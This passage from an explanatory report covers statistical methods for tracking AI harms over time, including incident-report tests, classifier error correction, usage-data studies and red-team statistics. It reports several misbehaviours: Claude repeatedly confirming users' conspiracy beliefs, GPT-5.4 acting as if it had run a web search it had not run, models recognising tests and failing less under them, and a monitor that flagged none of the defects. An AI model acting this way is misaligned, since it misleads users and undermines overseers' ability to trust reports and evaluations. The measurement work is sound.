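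The CUSUM takes much longer to detect small changes than large ones. With these settings, it would take about four months on average to detect a lasting rise to 15 cases a month, and more than a year to detect a rise to 12. A lower threshold would shorten both delays but cause more false alarms.

Both tests need a reliable expected count. They control only the errors caused by chance and repeated checks, so a change in reporting or use can still set off the alarm.

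### Active surveillance

Health agencies can calculate an expected count when they have records of everyone who received a product. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention works with large healthcare organisations that link members' vaccinations to their later diagnoses, so nobody has to suspect the vaccine or file a report. Analysts can, for example, compare the number of vaccinated people who had a seizure with the number expected from unvaccinated periods or from people who received another vaccine. They repeat the comparison as new records arrive, using sequential tests such as the maxSPRT.

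The FDA's Sentinel system does similar work for drugs and other medical products, mostly with insurance claims and electronic health records. The organisations that hold these records run the FDA's analyses on their own computers and return summary results. This gives the FDA a denominator, the number of people who used a product, without storing patient files centrally.

Active surveillance has its own errors. Diagnosis codes can be wrong, and people who take a drug may already be sicker than those who don't. Even in medicine, its use for finding unexpected harms is limited. Cutroneo and colleagues know of no national or regional system that routinely searches health records for new signals in common conditions as extensively as regulators search spontaneous reports.

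An AI version would have to link people's use of an AI system to what later happened to them. The AI company has the record of use, but a hospital, bank or employer usually has the record of the outcome. Linking the two would also raise serious privacy problems, particularly for conversations about health.

### Sequential tests for AI reports

The most developed proposal for AI uses reports from the people affected. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group accounts for a much larger share of the reports than of the exposed population. The method requires knowing the make-up of that population, but not how many people were harmed.

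One version works like a series of bets. Suppose young men are 10% of vaccinated people, and the analyst wants to know whether they account for more than 20% of reports of a side effect. The test starts with an imaginary dollar. Each report about a young man multiplies it by 1.4, and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If young men's true share of reports is 20%, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20, the threshold for a warning, is at most 5%, however often the analyst looks. If their true share is 50%, the money would typically reach $20 after about 26 reports. The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive and uses a higher threshold when it tests more groups.

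The researchers tried three versions of the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and the degree of over-representation required. That would have been between 22 February and 20 April 2021. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting version flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, compared with about 20 for a more conservative version.

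The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so the dates don't show how quickly the tests would have found an unknown problem. But the experiment shows that a sequential test can identify the most affected group from a modest number of reports when the difference is large.

The betting test needed far more reports when a group's over-representation was closer to the threshold for flagging it. The researchers simulated complaints from 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019, looking for groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. If everyone who was refused a loan complained, the test needed an average of 519 reports to flag a group that was over-represented by more than 20%. With an 80% threshold, it needed 9,977.

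Differences in who reports can also lead the test to flag groups that face little extra risk. In one simulation, applicants in worse financial health were more likely to complain. With a required over-representation of 60%, the fastest version of the test stopped after an average of 271 reports. The groups it flagged really were over-represented among the reports, but their true rate of harm was only 5% above average. The proposed remedy is to assume a limit on over-reporting. If no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as average, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must have at least 1.4 times the average risk.

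Like the proportional reporting ratio, this method would miss a harm that doubled for every group at once. A company could come closer to detecting a trend by comparing model versions instead of groups of people. If a new version handled 30% of conversations but accounted for 60% of harm reports, that would be a warning sign if users of both versions were equally likely to report. Outsiders could not run this test unless the company published each version's share of use.

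Dolin and colleagues propose formal tests for medical AI that predicts a diagnosis or a patient's risk. A hospital would first test whether its patients or data have changed, then whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Their paper reports no experiment and excludes generative models such as chatbots.

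Most of the work is checking the tool's answers against confirmed diagnoses. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A one-sided test for any fall would need about 540 confirmed cases before the change and 540 after it for 80% power. If the hospital tolerates a fall of 2 percentage points and tests only for a larger one, it would need about 1,500 cases in each period. Monthly testing would require even more.

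*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommends adverse event reporting systems for AI products generally. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe one in which people would report problems with a specific AI system, and an administrator would combine the reports and act when they showed a pattern. The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. They add that existing AI incident databases cover many different systems, so analysts have little to compare within any one product.

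Organised campaigns could flood such a system with complaints. If an AI company ran the system, it would know when it had changed its model and how many people used it, but it could withhold unwelcome results. An independent organisation could publish its findings, but without the company's usage figures it could not calculate how many reports to expect.

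## Measuring rare harms in usage data

Usage data avoids two of the problems with incident reports. A company knows how many conversations its system has had, so it doesn't need to estimate exposure, and its software can search conversations that no user or journalist reported. Usage datasets are also far larger. If a harm appears in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of a million contains about 1,000 cases, and comparing two such samples would reliably reveal a rise of 13%. Samples of 100 million would reveal a rise of about 1.3%.

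These figures assume that someone has identified every case correctly. People can't read a million conversations, so a classifier, usually another language model, labels them and makes some mistakes. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year at the image-sharing site Pinterest. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. With 10,000 to 100,000 labeled items a day, it can detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. But for many rules, most of the day-to-day variation comes from labeling mistakes and shifts in topic rather than sampling error, so labeling more items does little to reduce it.

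### How classifier errors enter a trend

Prevalence is the share of conversations in which a harm or warning sign is present. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged conversations are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

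If a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, about 86% of the flags from a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity will be false. A million conversations would contain 1,000 true cases, of which the classifier would flag 800. It would also wrongly flag 0.5% of the other 999,000, or 4,995.

| What changed | True cases | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
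| Nothing (baseline) | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 0.58% |
| Harm doubles | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,990 | 0.66% |
| Specificity slips to 99.4% | 1,000 | 800 | 5,994 | 0.68% |
| Harm halves and specificity slips to 99.4% | 500 | 400 | 5,997 | 0.64% |

Doubling harm raises the share of conversations flagged by only 14%, while a 0.1-percentage-point drop in specificity raises it by 17%. In the last row, the share flagged rises by 10% even though harm has halved. With a million conversations in each period, all of these changes would be statistically significant.

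A change in sensitivity matters much less here. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the share flagged would drop by less than 2%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rare violations in general. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false flags as true ones.

Specificity can fall when a classifier's model is replaced or its instructions are reworded. Pinterest's engineers compared several language models on items that experts had already labeled. For one rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18 percentage points more of the violations than Claude Opus 4.6, but its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. These test items are probably harder than ordinary content, so the gap in false-positive rates may be smaller in daily use. But a gap of 0.1 points would be enough to create the false trend in the table.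 Specificity can also change when the classifier stays the same. For example, a classifier for violent intent might produce more false alarms if more people started using a chatbot to write crime fiction.

The standard remedy is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the equation above to recover the true prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

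In the baseline case, the formula turns 0.58% back into 0.1%. But if specificity slips to 99.4% and the analyst unknowingly keeps using 99.5%, the formula turns 0.68% into 0.23%, so a harm that hasn't changed appears to have more than doubled. If specificity instead improved to 99.6% unnoticed, the formula would give a negative prevalence. To use the correction for a trend, the analyst needs a fresh and very precise estimate of specificity for each period.

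### How many conversations people must check

To estimate specificity, reviewers check a random sample of conversations and the analyst counts how many of the harmless ones (the negatives) the classifier flagged. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the example classifier. The true prevalence is 0.1%, so a margin larger than 0.1 percentage points is too wide to distinguish that prevalence from zero.

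| Negatives checked | False flags expected | Margin on specificity | Margin on corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | ±0.44 points | ±0.55 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | ±0.14 | ±0.17 |
| 100,000 | 500 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.02 |

Dobi and colleagues derive a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected prevalence and show that, when violations are rare, most of it comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. They therefore use the number of negatives to decide how many items humans check. They also draw those items from the same random sample as the daily estimate, because a classifier's error rate can differ between hand-picked and ordinary content.

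In the example, detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 130,000 human-checked conversations in each period, nearly all of them negatives. Detecting a 20% rise would take more than 3 million.

Other methods make better use of the time people spend checking conversations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which measures the classifier's average error on a random human-checked sample and subtracts it from the classifier's overall result. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction when the samples are large. A tuned version gives a less informative classifier less weight. The first four rows below use the paper's variance formulas and assume that the classifier has processed so many conversations that sampling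 error in the share flagged is negligible.

| Method | Human checks per period to detect a doubling |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 130,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 83,000 |
| People read random conversations, with no classifier | about 24,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | about 20,000 |
| People check only flagged conversations | about 150 |

With a harm this rare, the first two methods give worse estimates than ignoring the classifier and having people read a random sample of conversations. Both methods subtract a large and uncertain number of false flags from a total that is only slightly larger, a step that reading a random sample doesn't require.

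Checking only the flagged conversations takes by far the least work because people remove the false flags directly. They would confirm about 14% of the flags at baseline and about 24% if harm doubled. But the method works only if sensitivity stays the same. If harm doubled while sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the number of confirmed cases wouldn't change. Testing for a drop in sensitivity requires looking for missed cases among the unflagged conversations, where only about one in 5,000 is a true case.

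Pinterest uses a version of this check when its system reports an unusual change. Before accepting the change as real, the engineers relabel the same items and send the violations that most influence the estimate to experts.

### When a monitor flags nothing

No correction helps if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check for failed conversations flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When no conversations are flagged, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

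Zero flags can put an upper limit on the true failure rate only if someone has measured the monitor's sensitivity. If a monitor flags none of 100 conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its long-run flag rate is about 3%. If it catches 80% of failures, the limit on the share of conversations containing a failure is about 4%. If it catches 20%, the limit is about 15%, and if it catches none, there is no limit.

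The language model had flagged many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes made a conversation fail the final check. The developers had built that check to respond only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The model's scoring scheme also had no category for mistakes such as losing track of an order, so it recorded nearly all of those under "brand voice". The conversations came from a program that favoured difficult orders, so the defect rates don't describe ordinary customers. But any monitor could have the same weakness, and a company whose monitor found zero cases every quarter would report a flat trend.

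Human reviewers also miss cases. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The sample sizes above were calculated as if reviewers made no mistakes, so the samples needed in practice are larger.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potential suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, the second figure would be about 560,000 people.

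OpenAI's warning about small differences in measurement applies to both figures. The company says the figures may also change materially as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behavior changes. It says it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases, and compares this to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its classifiers, so readers can't apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the specificity per user were 99.85%, false alarms alone could produce a figure of 0.15%. This is an extreme case, since some ChatGPT users certainly are suicidal, but it shows how accurate a classifier must be for a figure this small to be reliable without correction.

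Rates also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI's figures for messages are much lower than those for users, with 0.01% of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. A user counts as a case if any conversation that week qualifies, so heavier use raises the share of users flagged even if conversations don't change. For example, if every conversation had the same small chance of being flagged and the typical user went from 10 conversations a week to 15, the share of users flagged would rise from 0.15% to about 0.22%.

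According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February. Applying the earlier rate of 0.15% to that number gives 1.35 million people instead of 1.2 million, but the increase reflects only growth in use. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports that OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October. A prevalence among teenagers couldn't be compared with the 2025 figures, which were not limited to teenagers.

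A new figure for all users would be comparable with the 2025 figure only if OpenAI had kept the same definitions and classifier, or had also run the new classifier on the 2025 conversations. Suppose the new figure were 0.20%. With hundreds of millions of users, chance couldn't explain the increase, but a drop of 0.05 percentage points in the classifier's specificity could explain all of it.

OpenAI reported one trend from real traffic. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of responses falling short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, compared with the version released that August. If the grader and its error rates stayed the same, false positives would make the measured fall smaller than the real one. But OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to avoid the bad answers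 described in the guides more than other bad answers. The 65% figure would then overstate the improvement.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues conducted the most detailed public study of a rare harm in usage data. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Their main sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion.

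The most common severe type was potential distortion of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. In one group of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the most common type each day at the same rate.

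Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

These ratings measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%.

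Sampling error is small, with a 95% range of roughly 0.072% to 0.080% for severe reality distortion. But that range leaves out classifier error, which is much harder to rule out. The researchers compared Opus's ratings with a person's on only 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time.

That comparison is far too small to establish specificity. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 cases, nearly the whole total. Even if it had made no such mistake in 50 conversations, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. In a separate test, the first screen made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers say their method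 gives a broad picture rather than a high-precision estimate.

### Why the share of flagged conversations rose

A single week can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. So for the historical analysis, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. They took 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 a month except for a smaller final month. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Signs of user vulnerability rose the most, and moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of rated conversations by November.

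Chance can't explain a sustained rise in samples this large. At a rate of 4%, the margin of error for a full month is about 0.2 percentage points. A change of classifier can't explain it either, because the researchers ran the same models and instructions on every month's data. However, the classifier's error rates could still have changed as the conversations changed.

The six topics with the highest rates, including mental health and personal relationships, all became more common. But the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Conversations within a topic may still have shifted, for example from general questions about anxiety to conversations during a crisis.

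The researchers also report a correlation of 0.92 between how common mental health was as a topic each month and the rate of potential distortion in mental health conversations. They say this is consistent with users preferring such conversations but acknowledge that other factors could explain it. Two quantities that both rise over 14 months will usually be strongly correlated, so the correlation adds little evidence about the cause.

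New models may have contributed to the increase, which roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers argue that a release can't fully explain the increase, because it continued over several months instead of appearing all at once. This is weak evidence, since people may have adopted the new models gradually or changed how they used them over time. Comparing old and new models on similar conversations in the same month would be a better test.

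The users may also have been more vulnerable, more willing to talk about their problems, or different people. The researchers think a general rise in vulnerability is unlikely, but they can't distinguish among these explanations with their data.

The remaining possibility is a change in who gives feedback, or about what. Interactions with potential for distortion received more thumbs up than average, and the overall share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% to 83.6% over the period. But even if every flagged conversation had a thumbs up, this shift would have increased the flagged share by only about 10% (83.6 ÷ 75.7 = 1.10). From May to July 2025, when the sharp increase began, the thumbs-up share rose only from 81.5% to 83.7%, which could have increased the flagged share by less than 3%.

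This weakens the researchers' suggestion that the share rose because better models drew fewer complaints about basic failures. If those complaints were mostly thumbs down, their disappearance could explain only a small part of a sharp rise. But we can't tell from the mix of ratings who gave them. If more people in distress started pressing thumbs up, the flagged share could have risen without any change in Claude's conversations overall.

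The study is therefore good evidence that conversations with potential for distortion became more common among those that users rated. It is much weaker evidence about all Claude conversations, and it doesn't establish that Claude became more harmful. Repeating the random sample from December with the same classifiers would avoid the bias that comes from studying only conversations that users chose to rate.

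### What usage data leaves out

A company can see a harm only if it leaves a trace in the data the company keeps. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They would have missed someone who ended a marriage on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later. They therefore describe their rates of actual harm as a probable lower bound. They found no cases in which Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgments, but warn that this is not evidence that none occurred, since people may never notice such a change.

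A trend in these traces can also differ from the trend in harm. If Claude started remembering earlier conversations, more users might return to say that its advice had gone badly, and the measured rate would rise even if the advice had stayed the same. The rate would fall if distressed users stopped coming back.

The data also cover only one company's product. The researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies because models behave differently and attract different users. They have published their classifier instructions so that other companies can repeat the analysis. Without a shared method, the published figures aren't comparable. For example, OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while the 0.076% for Claude is the share of conversations in which the model could seriously distort a user's beliefs.

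Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Their developers publish the trained models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without sending any conversations back, so no company can count those conversations or search them for harm.

This gap can create a false trend when people move between products. Suppose a company finds 1,000 conversations a month in which people use its chatbot to plan fraud. It tightens its safeguards, and 400 of those conversations move to an open-weight model. Even with a perfectly accurate classifier, the company's data would show a 40% fall in fraud planning, although the total across both products would not have changed.

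## What red-team results can say about a trend

Anyone can red-team an open-weight model, even if nobody can see how people use it, and testers can examine a new model before it has users. But a red-team test counts failures in a limited number of attempts, so chance affects the result. People also choose what to test, so the failure rate may be a poor guide to everyday use.

### When testers find no failures

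Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The probability of a clean result, with no failures in *n* trials, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is

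*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 after 3,000 clean trials. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and 100,000 of them raise the subject of the test. If those conversations resemble the test, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, testers would need 300,000 clean trials.

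*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published safety tests. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure, but a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones.

Two rounds of testing can also miss a large increase. If the first round finds no failures, a second round of the same size needs at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. With 3,000 trials in each round, the failure rate would have to rise from almost zero to about 0.26% for the comparison to detect the change reliably.

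The rule of three also requires counting trials correctly. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the model's last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the attempts depend on one another. A clean campaign, in which the expert finds no failure, can still be strong evidence of safety if the expert would usually succeed against an unsafe model and rarely against a safe one. If those probabilities were 90% and 10%, a clean campaign would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If they were 90% and 85%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. Testers can estimate the probability of success against an unsafe model by running the campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur finds that companies often build such models but almost never report the result.

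### Comparing two versions of a model

To compare failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the two-sided 5% level with 80% power, testers need about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent trials of each version, where 7.85 is the square of the 2.80 used earlier.

| Failure rate of the old version | Trials per version to detect a doubling | Trials per version to detect a halving |
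|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | about 430 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 47,000 |

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 trials of each version, and detecting a fall from 1.5% to 0.75% takes about 3,100. Kaur calculated the power of eight published tests, with 250 to 2,100 items each, to detect a halving from 1%. The power ranged from 15% to 59% with a one-sided significance test, but even the largest of the eight would have only about 47% with a two-sided one.

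Small tests also need suitable error bars. The usual formula for the standard error of a failure rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives zero when there are no failures, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

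### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each prompt repeatedly. But a prompt that causes one failure is likely to cause another, so the runs are not independent. If testers run each prompt *m* times and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is *ρ*, then

effective sample size = total runs ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

With 100 prompts, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 200. Ten runs of each prompt would have given about 180, and more runs of the same prompts could not raise it above 200. Spreading the same 10,000 runs over 1,000 prompts would give about 1,800.

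An analyst who treated the 10,000 runs as independent would expect to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to about 11.2%. With an effective sample size of 200 for each version, the rate would have to reach about 20%.

The correlation can be even higher in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. The median correlation was 0.74, and models usually solved a problem either every time or never. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar on the median model's score by only 14%. The correlation for harmful requests may differ.

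Prompts can also be related, for example when testers write many versions of the same request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The test therefore gave only about as much information as a ninth as many unrelated questions would have.

Repeating prompts helps much more when two models answer the same ones. The choice of prompts then affects both scores in much the same way, so most of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Much of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers, which repetition reduces. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 coding problems. If analysts treated the scores of two typical models as separate samples with one answer per problem, the scores would need to differ by about 11 percentage points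 to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers would reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

Published results don't always include enough detail for these corrections. A safety disclosure for Anthropic's older Claude 2 model, cited by Kaur, reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate a failure rate per answer.

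### Why failure rates on hard tests are not deployment rates

Testers choose hard cases because a model may handle nearly all ordinary ones correctly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says its error rates do not represent average traffic because the company built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell from 72.7% for the August version of ChatGPT's default model to 7.4% for the October version.

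Testing a new model on cases that an old model got wrong can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, but not the same ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model's failure rate would be near 100% and the new model's near zero, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI's improvement was probably real, because the company had worked on these problems, but the size of the measured drop in failures depends on how it selected the cases.

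OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report published with the model in March 2026, allows a direct check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the card's results on hard prompts with failure rates in real ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the comparison, and then for GPT-5.4.

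| Type of disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

According to the system card, GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of these hard prompts. The measured rate in its responses to users was about 0.04%, roughly 150 times lower, so the hard-prompt rate should not be read as the rate among users. No single factor converts one rate to the other, because the hard-prompt rate was about 60 times the rate among users for sexual content and about 350 times for self-harm.

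Failure rates on the hard prompts didn't always move in the same direction as rates in real use. Failures involving violent wrongdoing rose on the test but fell by more than a third in real use. The test found no extremism failures with either model, while the real rate rose more than fivefold, though the earlier rate was based on only a handful of cases. Failures involving non-violent wrongdoing fell in both, but they disappeared from the test and fell by only 14% in real use. The real rates also contain errors, because an automated grader labeled the responses.

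Across three model releases, 13 real failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts predicted the direction of seven of those changes. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the test had recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't indicate a direction.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose a more realistic test. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A grader then counts the failures. This method predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes. With so few cases, its advantage over the hard prompts falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

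The method can still be badly wrong about the size of a failure rate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Across all 20 types of misbehavior, the method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It did better where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases that matter most for detecting a trend.

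Outsiders can replay public conversations, though not private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. About 64% of the time, the results correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The model, the testers and the test set

Red-team findings can change between rounds because the model has changed, the testers have more skill or time, or the test set is different, and a headline failure rate does not separate these causes.

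The number of attempts alone can greatly change the success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a tester with ten independent attempts per request will succeed on about 10% of requests, and one with 100 attempts will succeed on about 63%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% with 392 attempts per request, and the other had a rate of 31% with one attempt.

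Small changes to the test set can matter as much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from a small open-weight model rose from about one in 7 million with the original wording to about one in 700 with the worst of 25 new wordings. Replacing old prompts with apparently equivalent ones could therefore create a false trend.

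Grader errors can also make models that fail equally often appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

Measuring **findings per hour** partly corrects for differences in effort. Suppose testers find 20 problems in 100 hours in one round and 30 in 300 hours in the next. The count has risen by 50%, but findings per hour have halved. The rate is a better measure than the count because more searching usually turns up more problems, as it did in the 2026 jump in known incidents. But testers often find the easiest problems first, which lowers the rate in longer rounds. Comparing only the first 100 hours of each round would reduce this distortion. It would not correct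 for skill, because testers who learned from the first round will find more per hour even if the model stays the same.

**Discovery curves** plot the number of distinct problems found against the number of tests. The curve flattens as new tests mostly turn up known problems. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, estimates its slope with a method that ecologists use for undiscovered species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal something new is

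number of problem types seen exactly once ÷ number of tests.

If 1,000 tests reveal 40 types of problem and 10 of them appear only once, the next test has about a 1% chance of revealing a new type, so testers should expect to run about 100 more tests to find one. If tests of a new model were still revealing new types at a higher rate after the same number of tests, that would suggest the model has more types of problem left to find. But this comparison also has low power. If the number of types seen once varies roughly like a Poisson count, it would have to rise from 10 to about 26 before testers could reliably detect the change.

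The estimate assumes that testers keep sampling the same way. If they find a weakness and spend the rest of the week repeating it, few problems will appear only once and the search will look nearly complete. If they move to an unexplored subject, the curve will steepen without any change in the model. The result also depends on which failures the testers count as the same type.

A fixed repeated test uses the same prompts, grader and number of attempts for every model, which removes most of the effect of testers' effort and skill. However, it can't find harms it wasn't designed to test for, and companies may train their models to handle its prompts. As failures approach zero, the test also loses power to detect further improvement.

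A fixed test can be misleading if models recognise it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. But models may not usually notice a test without being asked. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

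Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 2% when it does. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If a new version recognises three-quarters of them, the rate falls to 4%, even though both versions behave the same with real users. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

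### Extrapolating to rare failures

Replaying real conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen.

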